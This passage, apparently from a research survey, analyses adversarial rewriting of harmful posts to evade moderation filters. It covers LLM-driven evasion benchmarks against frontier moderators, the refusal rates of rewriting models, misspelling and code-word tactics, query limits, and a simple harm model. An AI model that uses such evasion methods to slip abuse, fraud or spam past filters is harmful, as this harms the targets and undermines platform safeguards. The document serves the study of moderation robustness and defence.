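Most of the classifiers discussed so far are small or old. EvoHarmBench, published by Jian and colleagues in August 2026, used seven leading general-purpose models as moderators, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark contains 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms, sorted into 229 groups with similar content. For each group, a language model had twelve rounds to revise a shared set of rewriting instructions, using the moderator's decisions and reasons as feedback. It kept a revision only if the group's score improved.

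After the twelve rounds, an average of 80.3% of the posts passed the moderator with their harmful intent still recognisable (the benchmark calls this measure ASR@Readable). The original posts, which people had already written to evade moderation, passed 38.4% of the time. The table shows how the result varied.

| Kind of post | Average success | Most resistant moderator | Least resistant moderator |
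|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic | 91.7% | 78.9% | 98.5% |
| Gambling and fraud | 89.8% | 71.2% | 97.7% |
| Advertising with contact details | 82.2% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Spam | 78.0% | 61.7% | 91.6% |
| Abuse | 62.5% | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| All posts | 80.3% | 73.0% | 88.8% |

Abuse was the hardest to get past moderation. This may be because an advertisement still works when reworded if readers can find the seller, whereas an insult depends more on its wording.

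The rewrites also worked on moderators that weren't used to produce them. Jian and colleagues made rewrites against one of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, then tested them on the other two, where 49% to 55% succeeded. The three moderators missed 32% to 37% of the original posts.

These figures are of little use for judging fluency because ASR@Readable doesn't measure it. The language model that rewrote the posts also judged whether their intent was still recognisable. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms either, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. That matters because, for advertising posts, moderators were instructed to let a post through when the evidence was weak, to avoid disturbing ordinary users. A stricter instruction might have stopped more of the rewrites, but probably more harmless posts as well.

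### Models that refuse or soften

Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for the rewriting in EvoHarmBench, partly because it refuses such requests less often than the leading models do. They then repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models doing the rewriting.

| Model that rewrote the posts | Success, all posts | Success, abuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% | 48.3% |
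| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.29% | 1.19% |

Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts before any rewriting, so twelve rounds with Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing, and GPT-5.5 made the posts much less effective. The comparison depends on judging as well as rewriting skill, because each model also judged whether its own rewrites had kept their intent. A stricter judge would lower the success rate even if the rewrites were equally good.

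GPT-5.5 failed mainly because it didn't fully comply with the requests. It refused, added a warning or produced a harmless version for 79.49% of them. About three in five of the remaining rewrites succeeded. GPT-5.5 may have complied mostly with the milder requests, so this doesn't show how well it could have rewritten the rest. But its overall result would be a poor guide to what an equally strong model without such safeguards could do.

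Models vary widely in how often they produce hate speech when asked. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for text about 34 identity groups, using plain requests and two known tricks for getting round refusals. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, two recent OpenAI models, produced no hate speech in 1,836 attempts each. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced it in 1,253 of 1,836. Another language model labelled most of the outputs, and it agreed with people on 88% of a sample. The tricks were old, so the zeros don't show that newer ones would fail. An attacker also needs only one model that complies, and anyone can download Mistral-7B-Instruct.

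Softening is harder to notice than refusal because the attacker still gets a fluent text, but one that no longer conveys the original message. Przybyła and colleagues found that the models in TREPAT often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. TREPAT's own filter rejected most of these rewrites because they differed too much from the original.

### When the offence is in the wording

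Even a fully cooperative model can't always help, because some toxic text has no polite equivalent. Rewriting "The referee is a clown" as "The referee made several mistakes" makes it polite but removes the contempt that made it an insult.

In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) met this problem while doing the opposite of an attack. To create training data for programs that clean up text, they asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite 11,905 hateful posts as harmless ones with the same meaning. It failed to produce an acceptable rewrite for 4,103 of them, often because it refused, even though the task was to remove the hate. A second set of instructions recovered only 474, so the finished dataset, ParaDeHate, leaves out 30% of the posts. Some of those had probably just triggered a safety rule, but the paper notes that human writers in an earlier project also found toxic texts that they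 couldn't make harmless without changing the meaning.

When a language model does produce a rewrite, it tends to be fluent but less faithful to the original. Yuan and colleagues trained the same small model on ordinary toxic comments paired with rewrites, either by people or by GPT-4o mini. With the human rewrites, a classifier judged 71% of the model's output fluent, and the output's average similarity to the original was 0.85. With GPT-4o mini's rewrites, fluency rose to 91% and similarity fell to 0.70.

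Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern in attacks on hate-speech filters. Of the five attacks they compared, paraphrasing by a language model gave the most fluent text but was the least likely to keep a post as hateful as the original. They read ten paraphrases aimed at Perspective API. Five no longer targeted the same group, and four were no longer hateful. Ten texts are too few for a reliable rate, and the paraphraser was BLOOMZ-3B, a small model from 2022. A stronger model might keep the target group more often, but one with stricter safeguards might soften the text even more.

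Rewriting works much better when the correct label doesn't depend on the wording. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on a classifier that labels personal stories as true or invented. People and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, each had up to ten attempts to reverse the label on a story and saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt.

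| Who rewrote the story | Invented story labelled true | True story labelled invented |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

Llama's high success rate on invented stories came with no measurable loss of meaning. A separate group of 349 people judged whether each version followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the story. Llama's rewrites did as well as the originals, but the human rewrites did worse, so the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated human attempts before comparing success rates. Because the summaries were so short, this check would miss changes to small details.

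An invented story stays invented however someone words it, so the rewriting couldn't remove the property the classifier was meant to detect. Rewording an insult, however, can make it no longer insulting.

The 4.2% in the other direction suggests that Llama's rewrites moved towards features the classifier associates with truth, whichever verdict they were meant to produce. Even when the researchers asked only for a paraphrase, a single attempt got 35.4% of the invented stories labelled true, compared with 53.8% for a first attempt that aimed to fool the classifier. In moderation, a language model's tendency to write politely probably helps the attacker in the same way, since polite text gets lower toxicity scores. But the politeness can also make the message inoffensive.

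### What meaning and disguise still cost

*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) measures what remains of the trade-off in attacks on detectors of machine-written text, which are not moderation filters but face similar attacks. A language model trained only to evade one of these detectors succeeded 89.5% of the time, but its paraphrases fell below the study's minimum for automatically measured similarity. A version also trained to stay above that minimum succeeded 72.5% of the time.

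The similarity requirement lowered the attack success rate by 17 percentage points. TextFooler's rate fell by more than 70 points when Morris and colleagues tightened its limits, although the two studies measured meaning differently and set different limits. The smaller drop fits the idea that a language model has many more acceptable versions to choose from. However, it also depends on an automatic score, and such scores have often missed changes that people notice.

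In *Harder to Defend* (2026), three annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics rated toxic Chinese text at three stages of an attack. They scored each text from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for how likely it seemed to get past a filter with its harmful meaning intact.

| Stage | Naturalness | Apparent ability to evade a filter |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3.95 | 3.03 |
| Harmful meaning made more indirect | 4.20 | 3.77 |
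| Surface of the text disguised as well | 3.59 | 4.05 |

Making the text more indirect improved its ratings for both naturalness and evasion, so an attacker with a language model doesn't always have to give up naturalness to gain evasion. Disguising the surface of the text seemed to make it somewhat more likely to get past a filter, but also made it less natural than the first version.

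## When is evasive text dangerous in practice?

Awkward wording makes some kinds of text less harmful, such as false news stories, which do little damage unless someone believes them. But an insult can hurt its target however badly it reads. Platforms also impose restrictions that many laboratory attacks don't face, such as hiding the filter's scores and limiting how often a user can post.

### Does an alteration have to go unnoticed?

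Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that evasive text poses little threat, at least where people read it, if it has lost its harmful meaning or looks computer-altered. In one of their examples, an altered fake news story got past a detector but now mentioned a "Donald Hobo". Readers can tell that no such person exists, so the story is unlikely to mislead them.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that an attacker wants to get a message past the filter and have people understand it, and doesn't need to hide the alteration. They therefore prioritise fooling the classifier, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries. When these aims conflict with small changes, low perplexity or correct grammar, they think the attacker should give up the latter first, though they accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

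Both groups require the text to keep its harmful meaning and disagree only about whether it must also look natural. Tonni and colleagues contrast the two positions and give fake reviews and phishing emails as cases where readers' suspicion matters. For example, cybersecurity courses teach people to look for errors in an email before trusting it.

The two groups are also concerned with different edits. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed readers only about word-substitution attacks. They left out misspellings because readers notice them and spelling checkers can often reverse them. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary users rely on simple misspellings because these take no expertise. The survey's finding that readers suspected about 60% of adversarial texts is therefore weak evidence about the texts that concern Chen and colleagues.

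Chen and colleagues tested their view with ROCKET, a simple program that misspells words and adds unrelated ones. They compared it with earlier attacks on a BERT classifier that returned only its decision, without a score. People then rated how well the altered texts kept their harmful meaning, with a maximum rating of 2. The table gives the results for offensive tweets, and its last column is the success rate multiplied by half the meaning rating.

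| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning score | Estimated success with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 5% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 10% |
| DeepWordBug, lighter setting | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 | 41% |
| DeepWordBug, heavier setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 44% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 72% |

The estimates are rough, because the paper gives one meaning score for toxic text in general and halving that score doesn't give an exact share of texts. Even so, the misspelling attacks did far better than the word swaps. ROCKET also damaged grammar more than the other attacks, yet its texts had lower perplexity. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the language model they used to measure perplexity was trained on a lot of informal writing.

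The two DeepWordBug rows show that even an attacker who doesn't care about fluency has to balance getting past the filter against being understood. The heavier setting raised the success rate by 29 percentage points, but people recovered less of the meaning, so the estimated gain was only three points.

This was one experiment on a 2018 model, run by ROCKET's own developers, but newer evidence also shows that filters miss text readers recognise as harmful. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026), people recognised altered text as harmful more than 86% of the time, while the thirteen moderation systems tested flagged less than 1% of it.

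*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found no compelling case of a realistic attack that requires an unnoticeable change, though it considered mostly images, video and sound. A subtle change can help an attacker, for instance by making the attack easier to deny or delaying its discovery. But an attacker who can't find a subtle change can usually make an obvious one or start from different material.

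One of their examples is a pirated stream of a boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture or surround it with a large border to get past software that looks for copyrighted video. Viewers can see that someone has altered the picture, but they put up with it because they want to watch the match for free, so in effect they cooperate with the pirate. In another example, someone posts compromising pictures to embarrass a person. The people who see the pictures are neither partners in the attack nor its victims, but the attack works as long as they can recognise the person.

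The sender of an evasive message has to avoid raising suspicion when the reader is a fraud victim, who must mistake the message for something honest. Suspicion isn't a problem when the reader is an illegal seller's customer, who wants the message to get through.

### A simple model of harm

A simple formula shows how the reader's role can change which text is more dangerous:

harm per attempt = chance of passing × chance of being understood × chance of having its effect.

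The second chance applies only to texts that pass the filter, and the third only to texts that readers understand. Suppose an awkward text has an 80% chance of passing and a 60% chance of being understood, while a fluent text has a 10% chance of passing and a 95% chance of being understood. Suppose also that awkwardness doesn't change the effect of an insult but makes a false story only a tenth as credible. All these numbers are invented, and the effect of fluent text is set at 1 for easy comparison.

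| Text | Chance of passing | Chance of being understood | Relative effect | Harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, awkward | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Abuse, fluent | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Misinformation, awkward | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| Misinformation, fluent | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.095 |

Awkward abuse does about five times as much harm per attempt as fluent abuse, but awkward misinformation does only half as much as fluent misinformation. Awkward text becomes the less harmful kind when its credibility falls below about a fifth (0.095/0.48) of fluent text's. The two main surveys of readers can't show whether real misinformation falls below that point, because they measured whether people suspected that a computer had altered a review, not whether they believed it.

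A language model makes fluent text more likely to pass moderation. If the chance rose from 0.10 to 0.50, fluent text would score 0.475. Fluent abuse would then be nearly as harmful as awkward abuse, and fluent misinformation would be ten times as harmful as awkward misinformation. But language models often soften an insult when they rewrite it. If the rewritten insult had half its original effect, its score would fall to about 0.24, and the awkward version would be clearly more harmful.

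The model assumes that every effect is equally serious and that every post has one reader. It is useful for ranking versions of the same message, but not for comparing an insult with a fraud.

### Abuse

The target of an insult has to understand it but doesn't have to trust the sender or think the text well written. Targets can also work out a garbled message from context, since they know who sent it and what the argument was about, and they may have had similar messages before. Readability therefore matters much more than fluency, as Chen and colleagues argue.

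Validity still matters, as Dyrmishi and colleagues rightly argue. An attack that turns an insult into a compliment does not hurt its target, and neither does a coded slur that the target has never heard. The slur may still affect readers who know the code, because it can show them that they belong to the same group, and those readers are cooperating with the sender.

Threats are a partial exception, because the target has to believe them as well as understand them. But belief probably depends more on what the sender knows about the target than on spelling, so a clumsy message that includes the target's home address can still be frightening.

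Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll", who has no particular message to deliver and wants to get any objectionable material onto a service. A troll whose first post is blocked can write a completely different one, whereas most attack programs have to keep altering the text they started with. Success rates for altering a fixed set of texts can therefore understate how often a troll could succeed.

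### Spam and fraud

An advertisement can succeed even if most readers ignore it, as long as they can see it and find the link or phone number. Gilmer and colleagues point out that spammers, like trolls, can write their messages from scratch. A message only has to deliver the advertisement and doesn't have to resemble any earlier message that the filter blocked.

A low success rate is also tolerable when messages cost little to send. If a spammer sends 100,000 messages, 1% pass the filter, and one in 200 of those brings in a customer, the spammer gets five customers. Raising the share that pass to 2% would double the income, even though the filter would still stop 98% of the messages.

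In Chen and colleagues' tests, spam was among the hardest kinds of text to get past the classifier. Across two email collections and seven attack settings, the highest success rate was 6.5%. However, BERT labelled more than 99% of the unaltered emails correctly, which suggests that spam and ordinary mail in these old collections are easy to tell apart, so the results may not apply to short social media posts. In EvoHarmBench, the benchmark of Chinese posts, 78% of spam posts passed recent models after twelve rounds of rewriting, although users had already got the original posts past real filters.

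Fraud usually requires the victim to believe that a message really comes from a bank, an employer or a new friend, so awkward wording can make the fraud fail. Dyrmishi and colleagues' argument about phishing is strongest here. But the first message may only need to get a reply. If the conversation then moves to a private channel, the fraudster can write normally because later messages don't have to pass the platform's filter.

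A fake review has to be believable to persuade a shopper who reads it, but a five-star rating raises a product's average score even if nobody reads the text. Chen and colleagues ran ROCKET on computer-generated reviews, and it fooled the classifier on 97.2% of them with an average of 37 queries. The rate was 38.7% on beauty product reviews, where the classifier had to identify reviews without a verified purchase. Neither result shows whether shoppers would have believed the altered reviews.

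### Misinformation

A false claim works only if readers believe it, and it does more harm if they also share it. Awkward wording should make both less likely because it makes the claim less credible. Word-substitution attacks can also change the names and dates in a claim, which may turn it into a different false claim or even a true one.

People who already agree with a claim may forgive bad grammar, and may even know that the sender misspelled a word to get it past a filter. They are then more like the viewers of the pirated boxing match than the victims of a fraud. Awkward sentences in the body of a post also matter less if the post spreads because of its headline.

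Chen and colleagues' tests show how hard it is to get evidence about this kind of harm. On one collection of news articles, no attack fooled the classifier on more than 7.2% of texts. On another, BERT-Attack reached 30.6%, but it needed an average of 5,102 queries per article. In the first collection, satire, hoaxes and propaganda from three websites are labelled untrustworthy, and articles from an archive of news agencies are labelled trustworthy. The second separates satirical news from ordinary news. A classifier could do well on both by learning how each publisher writes, without checking whether their claims are true.

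Fluent rewriting is probably a more serious threat here than misspelling. A language model can keep a story credible while changing the features the classifier relies on. But it may also hedge the false claim so much that the claim is no longer false.

### Trade in banned goods

Buyers of banned goods are the clearest case of readers who cooperate with the sender. They go looking for the message, have a reason to learn its code and are unlikely to report it. They have to trust the seller, but that trust can come from earlier deals or a friend's recommendation, so it depends little on how the message is worded.

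Suppose a forum forbids people to resell concert tickets, and its sellers start calling tickets "umbrellas". "Two umbrellas for Friday, message me" is short, grammatical and natural. Regular buyers understand it, while other members see a slightly odd offer of umbrellas. If regular buyers make up 10% of the forum and 90% of them understand the post, compared with 5% of everyone else, the share of all readers who understand it is

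0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%.

Random readers in a study would find the post unreadable, but nearly all of its intended customers understand it. Being unreadable to others even helps the seller, because members who don't understand the post have no reason to report it. Attracting new customers is harder, because the seller has to make the code easier to learn, and moderators can then learn it too.

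There is little direct evidence on how well posts promoting illicit goods evade filters. Chen and colleagues cite security research in which people promoting illicit goods and services online used simple tricks instead of the complicated attacks academics had proposed. Jian and colleagues collected some of their Chinese posts from shopping and local-service platforms, and list coded expressions among the methods users had tried. But the five categories in their benchmark don't include banned goods, so it has no success rate for posts promoting them.

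### What real users write

People alter words online all the time, often for reasons unrelated to moderation. Le, Lee and colleagues, in *Perturbations in the Wild*, searched 18 million sentences from nine collections, including online comments, tweets and search queries. Their program, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike but are spelled differently, such as "stupid" and "stuupid". It found more than 600,000 variants.

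These variants come from what people actually write, but the writers weren't necessarily trying to evade a filter. Although Le and colleagues chose collections with a lot of offensive material, most of the text ANTHRO drew on wasn't abusive. Someone who types "stuupid" may want emphasis, be joking or have held a key down too long.

The collection is better evidence on whether misspelling makes a text suspicious. Le and colleagues took more than 3,000 offensive words, generated altered spellings of each, and searched 34 million comments on news sites for them. The comments contained 55.7% of ANTHRO's spellings, but only 7.1% of those from TextBugger, a program that imitates human typing errors, and 0.27% of those from DeepWordBug. ANTHRO had an advantage because it had learned from similar comments, but the gap is very large.

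Crowd workers and professional annotators compared comments altered by ANTHRO with comments altered by TextBugger. Both groups judged ANTHRO's more likely to be written by a human in about 70% of comparisons. Some said they had seen the same spellings on Reddit or YouTube. Misspellings are easy to spot, as Dyrmishi and colleagues say, but they can still be effective because readers may not suspect a computer.

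Ordinary misspelling did much less damage to a filter than a deliberate attack. Le and colleagues tested Perspective API on 200 toxic comments. Its precision was 0.95 on the original comments, 0.90 when human spellings replaced a random quarter of each comment, and 0.82 when they replaced half. When a program instead searched human and TextBugger spellings for the ones that best fooled a classifier, precision fell to 0.12. Most of the drop came from the search, which requires many queries.

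The 5,002 posts behind EvoHarmBench are stronger evidence of deliberate evasion. Each had escaped moderation on a Chinese platform before a user reported it. Jian and colleagues used a language model to select posts that showed signs of evasive rewriting, and five professional moderators then recorded what each post really meant and how its writer had disguised it. Two moderators labelled each post independently, and a third checked their labels.

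These posts show that people evade real filters and that at least some readers understand the result. The success rate is unknown because the collection leaves out every post that a filter blocked, so the 5,002 posts could have come from ten thousand attempts or ten million. It also leaves out posts that nobody reported. It therefore probably contains too few messages to willing readers, such as satisfied customers, who lack an insulted user's reason to report a post.

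### What limits attackers

Many laboratory attacks need more attempts than an ordinary account would get. Przybyła and colleagues set a limit of 50 queries, noting that a platform would block anyone who sent thousands. At 50 posts a day, the 5,102 queries that BERT-Attack averaged on satirical news would take 102 days per article, while ROCKET's 19 queries per offensive tweet would take less than a day.

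An attacker can avoid posting limits by practising on a public moderation service. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, got permission to send Perspective API 50 queries a second. At that rate, 5,102 queries take less than two minutes, and Perspective returns a score for each one. The other classifier they tested, HateSonar, ran on their own computer and had no query limit. But text that fools a public classifier may not fool the platform's own filter.

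Attackers will soon be unable to practice on Perspective, though they can still download other classifiers. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, and its operators won't offer direct help with moving to a replacement. The closure also affects the publishers and platforms that use Perspective to moderate comments.

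Hidden scores also make an attack less efficient. Chen and colleagues found that earlier attacks did worse without scores than in the papers that introduced them. Some of that drop occurs because those attacks rely on scores, so an attack designed for yes-or-no answers might do better. CAMOUFLAGE, which uses language models to rewrite political claims, had some success with only ten such answers per claim.

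Account bans limit the number of attempts further. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban someone the first time they try to upload a forbidden picture. Suppose a forum is more lenient and bans an account after three blocked posts. If each fluent post has a 10% chance of passing, as in the model above, the chance that at least one of the first three passes is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

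With ten accounts and thirty attempts, the chance that at least one message gets through rises to 96%. Both figures are too high because real attempts aren't independent, and a filter that blocks one version of a message will probably block similar ones. A ban is still a much stronger defence when new accounts are expensive or slow to set up.

User reports and human review work best on text that unwilling readers can understand. The target of an insult can report it only after reading it, so a report limits how many other people see the post but doesn't prevent the harm to the target. Gilmer and colleagues note that user reports can make it reasonable for a platform to use a fairly weak classifier. Relying on reports and review works less well for coded sales posts, which customers won't report and a moderator may take at face value. It also works poorly for convincing misinformation, because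 readers who believe a story have no reason to report it.

Filter updates can stop a known alteration from working. When Kahu and Ahuja resubmitted the altered comments that had fooled Perspective in an earlier paper, the service gave them high toxicity scores. They mention this only in passing and don't say how many comments they tried. Their paper appeared in 2025 but places events of 2018 "last year", so the tests probably date from about 2019.

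Attackers can find new alterations, however. The most effective one that Kahu and Ahuja tried evaded detection for 86.8% of hateful text. For Perspective, they counted any fall below 0.66, where their top category started, as evasion, so a drop from 0.67 to 0.65 was enough. A platform with a lower threshold would still have caught some of those posts.

Gilmer and colleagues describe moderation as a repeated game in which the order of moves matters. If attackers commit to one method first, the defender can collect examples and train a filter on them. If the filter comes first and stays the same, attackers can keep looking for its weaknesses. In their email example, researchers built a spam filter to handle the deliberate misspellings common at the time. It was useful, but no spam filter was perfect even years later. Frequent updates keep attackers from relying on one trick for long, although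 retraining can make a filter flag more harmless posts.

### From success rates to harm

An attack success rate gives every text the same weight, but posts reach very different numbers of people. Suppose one attack gets 80 of 100 posts past a filter and 20 people see each of them, for a total of 1,600 views. Another gets only 10 of 100 through, but they are fluent enough for people to share, and 1,000 people see each one. The second attack gets 10,000 views, more than six times as many, despite its lower success rate.

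The danger also depends on how long a post stays up. If a post gets 100 views an hour and a user reports a crude version after two hours, it will have had about 200 views. A smoother version that stays up for two days would get 4,800. Laboratory tests usually end once the classifier has labeled the post, so each version counts as one success.

The success rate also doesn't show how much the alteration added. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose a filter misses 30% of unaltered insults and everyone understands them. By the formula above, the harm per attempt is 0.30 without any alteration. The awkward version raises this to 0.48, an increase of only 0.18, although its 80% chance of passing makes the attack look much more powerful. If the filter missed very few unaltered insults, nearly all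 of the 0.48 would come from the alteration.

Platforms' transparency reports can help measure the scale of moderation but are not much help in measuring evasion. They typically count the posts a platform removed and the posts it restored after an appeal showed that it shouldn't have removed them. An evasive post that nobody reports appears in neither count, so a fall in removals could mean that users are breaking the rules less often or that they have become better at hiding it.

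Even a low rate of missed posts can matter on a large service. If a platform's filter checked ten million posts a day and wrongly allowed 0.1% of them, 10,000 harmful posts would get through daily. To estimate the real number, the platform could ask people to label a random sample of the posts its filter allowed. The labellers would need to know the slang and codes of the communities they check, or they would miss coded posts too.
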